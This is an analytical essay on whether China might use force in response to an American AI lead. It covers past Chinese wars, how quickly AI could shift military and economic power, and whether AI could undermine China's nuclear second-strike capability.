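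China has also held back when Washington calmed its fears. In 1962 the Nationalists were preparing to attack the mainland, and China moved five divisions to the coast. An American ambassador then told his Chinese counterpart that Washington did not intend to support an attack, and no fighting followed. Fravel describes similar cases in 1999 and 2002, when Taiwan's presidents made statements that sounded like claims to independence and American officials quickly distanced themselves from them.

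**Korea, 1950.** China's first big war falls outside Fravel's count because it was not about territory that China claimed. American-led forces had crossed into North Korea and were heading for the Chinese border. Beijing warned through the Indian ambassador that it would intervene, Washington did not believe it, and Chinese troops attacked that autumn. *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of Chinese threats, treats this as failed deterrence, in which China signals that it will fight, the adversary carries on and China feels bound to act. The historian Chen Jian puts more weight on Mao's revolutionary ambitions. China had no atomic bombs when it attacked the forces of a country with about 300. But it was reacting to an army already near its border rather than to a forecast, and its Soviet ally had just tested a bomb.

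**India, 1962.** China and India disputed a Himalayan border where much of the land was empty. China had been setting up posts there since the late 1950s, and in November 1961 India responded by pushing its own posts forward. By the following summer India had built 36 in the western sector, taking in about 3,000 square kilometres, so each government in turn saw itself losing ground. China launched a large offensive on 20 October 1962, won easily and then withdrew.

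In *China's Decision for War with India in 1962*, Garver reconstructs the decision from Chinese accounts. Mao told his generals that a successful blow would guarantee at least thirty years of peace, but Chinese and Indian troops were fighting again within five years. Waiting was risky because snow would soon close the mountain passes and India might be better prepared by spring. Garver thinks Chinese leaders read the border situation fairly accurately but were badly wrong about Tibet. They believed India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, wanted to detach Tibet from China, although India had formally recognised Chinese rule there in 1954 and had helped to keep Tibet's appeal off the UN agenda. Mao attributed India's sympathy for Tibetan rebels to a hostile plan and overlooked the domestic pressure on Nehru. Beijing could misread the ties between Washington and American AI companies in the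 same way.

In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union doubled its infantry divisions in the Russian Far East and Mongolia and began patrolling the Chinese border aggressively. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 made Beijing even more nervous. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Some historians think Mao also wanted a foreign enemy to rally a country in turmoil from the Cultural Revolution.

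China, with only a small, new nuclear arsenal, was now attacking a nuclear superpower, and Moscow also had a motive to strike before that arsenal grew. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. The response was discouraging. Soviet planners also could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and they risked a long war with the world's most populous country. The threat seems to have helped bring Beijing to border talks, which opened in October, but historians disagree about whether Moscow ever meant to strike or was only trying to frighten Beijing into talking.

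**Vietnam, 1979.** Vietnam signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978 and invaded Cambodia, a Chinese ally, the following month. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, feared Soviet encirclement and sent more than 200,000 troops across the Vietnamese border in February. They withdrew within a month after heavy losses, and Vietnamese forces stayed in Cambodia for another decade. Fravel leaves the war out because its main aim was to resist Soviet and Vietnamese expansion, not to settle the border. That makes the war more relevant to the AI argument, since China was fighting over a general shift in power. But China attacked Vietnam, the weaker partner, rather than the Soviet Union.

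### Objections to the pattern

Fravel himself attributes at most twelve of the sixteen uses of force to a worsening position. His study also omits Korea and Vietnam, two of China's largest wars. A doctoral thesis from Taipei, 黃 (2012), *中共對外使用武力之動態衝突抉擇模式*, includes both. It finds a preventive motive in all six conflicts it examines, including Korea, India, the Soviet border and Vietnam, and that Chinese leaders misjudged the situation beforehand. But only one of its seven cases ended without force, so it provides little evidence of how often China fears decline and does nothing.

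Fravel's article contains some evidence that China responded to a worsening position in the Paracels and Spratlys with force only when it had a usable military option. In 1959 South Vietnam expelled Chinese fishermen from part of the Paracels, and in the early 1970s other countries began occupying the Spratlys. China's position was plainly getting worse both times, but it lacked the navy to respond. China took the rest of the Paracels in 1974 and moved into the Spratlys only in 1988.

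Another explanation is that China fights when its rivals are distracted. In *How China Chooses War and Why India Should Worry*, a book extract published by The Wire, former Indian foreign secretary Vijay Gokhale thinks it was no coincidence that China's 1962 war with India unfolded during the Cuban missile crisis. The dates fit less well than they seem to, because China attacked two days before President Kennedy announced the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Garver thinks Moscow may have hinted at its plans beforehand, but the approaching winter explains the timing without any such hint. Gokhale also accepts that Beijing fights when it believes events are turning irreversibly against it, so his account overlaps with Fravel's.

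China has also changed its methods. Zhang (2019) found that since 2007 it has mostly used economic and other non-military pressure in the South China Sea, even though its forces have grown much stronger. When Japan's government bought three of the disputed Senkaku Islands in 2012, China escalated the dispute without fighting a battle. Fravel (2016), in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, interprets this as another response to a weak position. In China's deadliest recent clash, in the Galwan valley in 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones.

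### How far the precedents reach

Fravel's theory concerns China's standing in a particular dispute, and he contrasts it with the work of Thomas Christensen, who looks at China's overall position in the world. A general American lead in AI would not obviously trigger the behaviour Fravel describes, but it might if Beijing thought the lead was about to put Taiwan out of reach. Five of the sixteen uses of force concerned Taiwan, and China has been more sensitive to American actions there than in any other dispute. Even over Taiwan, China has avoided direct combat with American forces since the Korean War, though *China's Forbearance Has Limits* warns that this record may not hold in a future crisis over the island.

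The precedents for attacking American AI directly are much weaker. No state has attacked the homeland of a strong nuclear power to stop it from developing a technology, let alone a largely civilian one. Japan bombed Hawaii before anyone had nuclear weapons. China fought Americans in Korea and Soviet guards on a river island, far from Washington and Moscow. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed them. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969, when it considered striking China's nuclear weapons programme, but it held back even though China's arsenal was tiny.

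The danger from a civilian technology is also harder to judge. Before the bombing, inspectors had measured Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which has few peaceful uses. A large data centre has many, so Chinese leaders would have much weaker evidence than Israel had when deciding whether one had become a mortal danger.

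## How far could AI shift power, and how fast?

To judge whether an American data centre was a mortal danger, Chinese leaders would need some idea of what the AI inside it could do to China. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the boldest claim, that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI: military and cyber attacks that no other state can resist, defences that can stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and information tools that can manipulate a rival's politics. The defences against nuclear strikes would matter most, because they might leave China unable to retaliate. But the other three could weaken China even if its nuclear forces stayed safe.

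None of these would follow automatically from having AGI, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). The paper sets out ways that either the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence.

### Faster weapons research

AI could speed up the science behind weapons. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, a navy would then have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar speedup across technology in general once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly.

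Research is only part of getting a weapon, though. A programme might need four years of design, followed by six years of testing, factory building and training. If AI did the design ten times faster, the weapon would arrive after 6.4 years instead of ten. Even if the design took no time, the weapon would still take six years.

Fearon, in a separate chapter of Kreps and colleagues, explains why the later stages are hard to hurry. Even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions" before it can be built, and then a military has to reorganise itself to use the result. A cleverer designer doesn't remove the problems that arise because the people involved have different goals and different information.

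How fast AI could shift power therefore depends largely on whether it can shorten the slow stages too. Better simulations might replace some tests, and robots might build factories faster. Cyber weapons are software and need no factory, so they could arrive years before new submarines or missiles.

### Autonomous forces in large numbers

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette et al., 2026), divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. AI changes the balance between quantity and quality because aircraft without pilots are cheaper and commanders can accept losing them.

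ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the study's main example, in which 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, lose to 950 simpler drones. The result comes from Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from around the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

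The RAND team estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost about a fifth as much as China's crewed J-20, so 950 of them would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. But the square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy. That is unrealistic over the western Pacific, where many cheap drones would lack the range to reach the battle.

It also isn't obvious that the United States would gain the most. China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of world manufacturing, far more than the United States, and dominates the market for small drones. If huge numbers of cheap drones win wars, AI may favour the country with more factories. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points to Ukraine, where each side counters the other's drones with jamming and even netting, and equipment rarely survives for long.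 A military with AGI would have to keep replacing lost equipment, so its rate of production would limit how much the AI helped.

Fearon expects better surveillance and firepower to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. If so, AI might make it harder for China to land troops on Taiwan without making it easier for anyone to invade China. Beijing would still count that as a loss, but a much smaller one than if AI produced the "wonder weapons" that enthusiasts expect.

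### Better intelligence and targeting

AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals much faster than people can. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that this shortens some decisions from days to minutes. But it finds that American headquarters, whose structure is about 200 years old, work too slowly to keep up.

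Better targeting could also help China. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the region, which are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

The side that wants to hide can also use AI. It could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. The RAND team argues that merging data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that no computer, however powerful, can be sure of solving in time. But this concerns the hardest cases, and an attacker may need only a good enough answer. A firmer limit is that no AI can analyse information it doesn't have. Front-line units and headquarters will each still know things the other doesn't, so the team expects commanders to keep setting goals and leaving the methods to local units.

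Superior intelligence would not take the risk out of war either. Germany beat France in 1940 with a plan that could have ended in disaster if French and British generals had understood it sooner. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best plan available, but that the plan would still be risky. He also expects early military AGI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could exploit.

### Cyber operations and propaganda

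Cyberattacks have rarely done broad, lasting damage to a country. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers struggled to predict the effects of their operations, complicated secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. AI agents would mainly relieve the shortage of experts, which Sulmeyer thinks has been the biggest constraint. He therefore expects AI to make cyber operations far more useful as strategic weapons.

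AI could shift military power fastest through cyberattacks, but these have limits. Weisiger notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and never came close to disabling the country. Even a very capable AI has no reliable way into a computer with no outside connection. Defenders can also use AI to write software with fewer flaws. The RAND team thinks this could eventually favour the defence, although an attacker who took over a defender's AI security system might gain access to the whole network.

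The most dangerous time would be after one side's AI learned to find flaws in old software but before the other side fixed them. Fearon accepts that a state able to protect its own networks while disabling an enemy's could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least in the short run. But he thinks that if both sides had good cyber weapons, each might become more reluctant to start a war, because neither could be sure its own systems would work.

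The claim that AI could reprogram a rival's politics is weaker. Fearon expects AI propaganda to increase division and distrust rather than produce mass obedience. Weisiger suspects that people would become more nationalist if they thought a foreign AI was behind a message. Still, division and distrust might be enough to frighten the leaders of a one-party state.

### Explosive economic growth

Growth could matter more than any single weapon, because a much larger economy can afford more of everything. At market exchange rates the American economy is roughly 1.5 times the size of China's. (Adjusted for local prices, China's is already larger.) If AI raised American growth to 20 per cent a year while China grew by 5 per cent, the ratio after five years would be

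1.5 × (1.20 / 1.05)⁵ ≈ 2.9

Other assumptions give very different results.

| Yearly growth | US economy relative to China's after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| US 20%, China 5% | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| US 20%; China 5% for two years, then 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| US 10%, China 5% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| US 2%, China 5% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| US 5%, China 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If China has the same boom as the United States two years later, the gap between them stops widening at about two to one. China would fall too far behind to catch up only if it could not copy whatever caused the American boom.

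Growth of 20 per cent a year would double an economy in less than four years. Even China's long boom after 1978 peaked at about 15 per cent in a single year. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a standard economic formula in which capital, such as buildings and machines, has a weight of 30 per cent in output and labour 70 per cent. If American capital grew by 5 per cent a year, the combined work of people and AI would have to grow by about 27 per cent a year to produce 20 per cent growth, more than tripling in five years. AI would have to do physical work as well as office work, or the slow-growing tasks would hold back the rest. Doing the physical work would take enormous numbers of robots.

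It would also take a great deal of investment. Sytsma puts world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year, which is less than 0.5 per cent of world output. He considers levels of up to 10 per cent, which would be comparable to a wartime mobilisation.

Sytsma's model has a leading economy and a following one. Better AI is used more widely, wider use provides lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The leader starts between three months and two years ahead. The follower eventually catches up in about 20 per cent of the simulated races. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the head start and how easily capital moves, the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

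Those alarming shares mostly reflect the model's inputs. One parameter determines whether a technological lead is self-reinforcing, and Sytsma drew its value from between −0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. Any value above zero represents an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the 4,000 races had one built in. Those races produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 races without an intelligence explosion, only 82, or about 5 per cent, ended with a gap that large. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of the AI. Sytsma does not offer the model as a forecast.

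Sytsma also tested what happens when the follower tries to slow the leader, for instance by restricting its access to advanced computing hardware. During an intelligence explosion, if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, strong measures prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12 per cent of cases. Strong early measures prevented it in about a quarter. A government that believed this model would want to act early but would still expect to fail.

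### How close is AI to improving itself?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. It has found that this length doubles roughly every four to seven months on tasks that mostly involve software. The length was about an hour in early 2025. If the trend held, models could handle tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, between late 2028 and late 2031.

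AI is also doing a growing share of the research that improves AI, which might speed that research up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The speedup could therefore look unimpressive until shortly before an intelligence explosion began, and Beijing might get little warning. But the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate, and researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

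In 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Progress in 2026 makes an earlier arrival look more plausible, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a country could put AGI to use.

### From models to factories and armies

According to Sytsma's figures, a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre project takes 15 months to five and a half years. Even smartphones, which were cheap and easy to use, took about four years to spread from 10 to 50 per cent of people.

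To use AI, armed forces have to buy equipment, train people and change their plans. Many of the security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought this process would determine how much AI mattered. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with a jaw wired shut. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) lists institutions, along with data, computing power and talent, among the things that determine who gains power from AI. The RAND team says the task is as much organisational as technological, and warns that militaries that merely add AI to their existing methods will lose to those that rethink them.

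Governments can move faster when they feel threatened. Ukraine went from making few drones to millions a year in about three years of war, and Washington might also suspend its usual procurement rules if it believed it was racing for survival. But most of the physical ways AI could shift power still look likely to take several years, which would give China time to respond. Cyber operations and AI research are the most likely exceptions. The pace of factories and training matters a great deal because gradual shifts in power are generally easier to bargain over than sudden ones.

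### The American lead in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading American laboratories have better models they have not released. The best Chinese models trail the public American ones by some months.

The United States has a larger lead in computing power. In May 2025 it had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, against 15 per cent for China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, though these figures are now a year and a half old. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. Such counts are a poor guide to computing power, since a giant campus and a small server hall may each count as one.

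Military adoption is much harder to compare because neither country publishes how well its AI works in the field. The Pentagon can buy from the world's leading AI companies, but if its headquarters are as slow as CSIS finds, access to better models may not improve its forces.

Several things could wear the American lead down:

- **Open-weight models.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which anyone can then download and adapt. This lets China's industry and armed forces build on one another's work, and it wins users abroad.
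- **Theft.** Someone who copied the weights of an American model would have the model without the cost of training it. China would still need chips to run it, though. If the split of 75 to 15 per cent still held, the United States could run five times as many copies.
- **Chip sales.** In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) still listed the question of how far to restrict China's access to advanced chips among the major decisions ahead in September 2026.
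- **Energy and manufacturing.** China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity faster. It also makes far more of the machines that AI would control.

China also trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, according to CFR, while the United States attracts the most talented. This American advantage depends partly on Chinese researchers continuing to move there. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, so even supporters of a larger lead don't treat it as permanent.

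### Could the United States be the side that declines?

The United States is counting heavily on the most advanced models for growth, while China is making narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products, alongside open-source platforms and wide adoption, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* cautions that the countries with the best models will not necessarily gain the most from AI. If several countries have good enough models, the largest gains may go to the one that uses them in the most factories.

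The American approach could also fail by going too fast. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country can reach advanced AI later than its rival and still come out ahead by handling accidents and disruption better. In an invented example, the United States gains 10 points a year from advanced AI but loses 4 to cyberattacks, failed systems and unrest, while China starts two years later, also gains 10 and loses only 1. China's total catches up six years after the United States starts. But China might just as easily handle the accidents worse, particularly if local officials hid them.

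If China were the one growing at 20 per cent a year and the United States at 5 per cent, China's economy would overtake the American one in just over three years, even at market exchange rates. Chinese leaders who expected this would have good reason to wait. The fear of decline would shift to Washington, where a former White House official has already urged agencies to prepare for extreme options, including strikes on Chinese data centres.

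AI could also favour each country in turn. The United States might gain first, through software and cyber operations, and China later, once its factories were mass-producing AI-controlled machines. In that case, Beijing would face a few dangerous years before recovering. Its best course would be to avoid war during those years, unless it believed that Washington would use them to prevent its recovery.

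## Could AI take away China's nuclear deterrent?

China could wait out a few dangerous years much more safely if it kept a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. As long as China can still destroy American cities in retaliation, the United States can't invade it or topple its government without putting millions of Americans at risk, however good American AI becomes. China would still lose wealth and influence by falling behind in AI, but that would not threaten its survival in the same way.

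*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, distinguishes two advantages that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear forces stayed intact, for example by using a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy. Even *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post presenting the paper's argument, calls undermining nuclear deterrence "a high bar".

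To take away China's nuclear deterrent, the United States would have to find and destroy the weapons before launch, block the order to fire, shoot the missiles down in flight, or combine the three.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues makes the fullest case that AI will not take away China's nuclear deterrent. It starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed the world because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to its rival's, and therefore on its population and wealth. North Korea has a minuscule economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not persuaded Kim Jong Un to give up those weapons.

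Fearon compares conflict in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about winning. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or, at the extreme, by using a few nuclear weapons. A side that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. AI could make the United States much stronger without making it care more about winning.

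China would almost certainly run a greater risk of nuclear war than the United States if the survival of the Chinese state were at stake. It is much less clear which country would run the greater risk over Taiwan, which Fearon lists among the places where strong feelings on both sides make nuclear war more likely. The ability to launch a second strike therefore protects China itself far better than it protects China's claim to the island.

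Fearon also argues that some limits apply to any intelligence. AI can't break the laws of physics. It can't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss, and it can't reliably forecast complicated events for which it has no data. A disarming nuclear strike is such an event, because thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. Even if an AI produced a brilliant plan, its owners would have no good way of knowing how likely it was to work.

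### What the United States would have to destroy

For decades China relied on a very small nuclear force. In the 1990s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, and the chance that a few would survive an attack seems to have been enough to deter one.

China has since built many more weapons. In its annual report on Chinese military power, published in December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that China had a stockpile in the low 600s of warheads through 2024, about three times its estimate for 2020, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. (The United States has about 3,700.) China has built roughly 320 new silos, or underground launch tubes, in three remote fields, and the Pentagon thought more than 100 already held missiles. China also has missiles on trucks, six submarines that carry 12 ballistic missiles each, and some nuclear-capable bombers.

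China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and it has traditionally kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime. But the Pentagon thinks it is moving towards launching on warning, which means firing once satellites and radar detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Silos can't move, and American satellites can see where they are, but launching on warning would make it much harder to destroy the missiles while they are still inside. It might also leave leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

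### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and big data analysis might expose mobile missiles and submarines. AI could help find them by combining clues from different sensors that are too faint to interpret alone. A submarine, for example, makes a little noise, its steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and under some conditions it leaves a wake that radar satellites can detect.

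In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines large constellations of these radar satellites, along with others that use lasers to search as deep as 200 metres below the surface. The lasers would need clear weather. The satellites would spot submarines only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once it was spotted.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who examined the same question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubt that any of this would be reliable enough. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that seawater blocks most radar, that the oceans are getting noisier as shipping increases, and that modern submarines are quiet enough to collide by accident. Most underwater drones have limited endurance, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. A country could also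 jam the sensors tracking its submarines, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

China's submarines may be easier to find than American ones, though. During parts of the Cold War the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Chinese submarines face a similar problem because a chain of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines lies between their bases and the open Pacific. They can stay near home, where Chinese ships and aircraft can protect them, but this gives the Americans a smaller area to search. Fearon's chapter mentions the stranger option of putting missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, a large lake in western China.

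China's truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see than its submarines, and AI is already good at picking out vehicles in satellite images. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides photographs for training the software. If AI narrowed down each launcher's position, an attacker would need fewer warheads to be sure of hitting it. But many countermeasures are cheap. Crews can hide launchers in tunnels or under netting, move them in short bursts, and send out decoys. In a crisis, China could also attack the satellites, although Washington might take that as the start of a war.

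### Why more data may not be enough

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer can be relied on to lift the fog of war. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, sets out his two reasons. The first is that faulty sensors or deliberate deception will make some of the data wrong. To work out which reports to ignore, the AI needs a theory about which sources are misleading, and more data from the same sources may not supply one.

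The second reason, which RAND's study of future warfare also describes, is that computing limits the merging of data from many sensors (sensor fusion). Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks, then photographs them again an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the first picture to those in the second. With a third picture, there are about 13 trillion ways to match them across all three. Good software uses shortcuts instead of checking every possibility, but these can fail, and an enemy who understood them could try to make them fail.

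Lin notes that this limit applies only to the hardest cases and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Such an answer would help a commander a lot in a conventional battle, where destroying most of the enemy's tanks may be enough to win. It would help much less with a disarming strike, because a few missed launchers could destroy a few of the attacker's cities.

Decoys would make an attack harder even if the computing is manageable. With five convincing decoys for each of 300 launchers, an attacker that couldn't tell them apart would face 1,800 targets. In 2025 the United States had about 1,700 long-range warheads deployed, and it would want to keep some in reserve. The defender also has an advantage because it can test its tricks against its own launchers, while the attacker has to guess what those tricks are.

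AI would also help with deception. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which would combine fake signals, radar deception and AI-generated fakes to overwhelm an enemy's analysts, according to Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the phrase for a superweapon that might undermine deterrence by hiding an attacker's intentions. Either side could use such a machine, but it looks more useful to China, which only has to keep some of its weapons hidden.

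### How good would a first strike have to be?

Suppose that China has 300 launchers, and that an American attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent, and on average three launchers survive. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 99.99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 97 per cent. Small improvements in reliability therefore make a huge difference, but only once reliability is already close to perfect.

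| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 300 | Chance that no missile gets through if defences stop 90% of those fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million | 22% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | 99.7% |

The last column assumes that each surviving launcher fires one missile. Against all 300 missiles, the same defences would let about 30 through, which would be a catastrophe for the United States. Against the few left after a first strike, they might stop every one. Beijing therefore has reason to worry about American missile defences even though they could not stop a full Chinese attack. A president who ordered the 99 per cent strike with these defences in place would still face about a one in four chance of losing at least one city.

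Real failures are often not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of destroying every launcher. Suppose a single software fault would ruin the whole attack 1 per cent of the time, and everything would work otherwise. Each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of destruction, and three still survive on average, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 5 per cent to 99 per cent. Or suppose the first explosions always warn the last three crews on the target list in time for them to fire. The averages are the same, but the attack never destroys every launcher.

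A shared cause can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose American planners believe they have a 97 per cent chance of complete success, but there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a trick they don't know about, which would save some of its launchers. Their true chance is then about 87 per cent. They couldn't discover the trick by testing if China was saving it for a war.

The value of a partial success is disputed. Many academics think it hardly matters exactly how many Chinese weapons survive, because even a tenth of them would devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage anyway, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If Beijing thinks Washington believes this, it may worry about American AI that could destroy most of China's launchers, though never all. In Fearon's auction, a president who expected to lose fewer cities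 might bid higher.

### Stopping the order to fire

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command networks, and also the hardest to assess. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. An attacker who broke into China's equivalent might blind its early-warning sensors or block a launch order.

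The usual defence is to keep the most important computers off outside networks and to have several independent ways of sending the same order. Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes, which no hacker could read remotely. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An attacker would probably also need to stay inside the network for a long time, risking discovery, and couldn't test its malware on the real system.

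A short disruption might be enough, however, if American missiles arrived before China recovered. Pimpale thinks that outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely, but that AI could confuse or delay them. Missiles fired from a nearby submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving China little time to sort out the confusion.

To guard against this, a state can arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone. China could do something similar, but the Communist Party has always kept tight control of its nuclear weapons and might be reluctant to let a submarine captain decide when to use them.

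### Shooting the missiles down

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its territory from long-range missiles. It built them to stop a small North Korean attack, and they have hit their targets in just over half of their tests. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, later named Golden Dome, to defend against powerful rivals as well as small ones. In May he said it would cost about $175 billion and take about three years. Other estimates are far higher, including one Winter-Levy mentions of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

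Golden Dome would include interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch, before they released warheads and decoys. But satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them would be out of range of a given launch. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that the United States would need about 16,000 orbiting interceptors to stop ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched together. At the same ratio, stopping 300 would take 480,000. Pimpale proposes tens of thousands, which could stop perhaps a few dozen missiles. That would be far too few to stop China's whole force, but might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike.

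AI could design lighter interceptors, predict a missile's path more accurately and get better at telling warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable data about Chinese decoys to learn the difference, and China could mislead American sensors during its missile tests. China could also build more missiles or use weapons that change course in flight.

Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop nuclear weapons that arrive by another route. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, since smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs past the border. His answer to the claim that AI would detect every attempt is "That would really be something." But smuggling would also be extremely dangerous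 for China, because it could start a war if American police found a Chinese bomb in Chicago.

### What if AI makes weapons cheap?

Most of the countermeasures so far depend on hiding or adding a missile costing less than finding or stopping one. Pimpale argues that a large American lead in AI could reverse this. In his example, a new missile costs China $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs the United States $10 million, so China can always afford to add more. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the United States could easily keep up.

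His own evidence doesn't quite support a fall that large. In the accounts he looks at, from the American space companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales take 21 to 22 per cent, and production takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and office work for free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost between $3 million and $5 million. To match the missile's price, production costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five.

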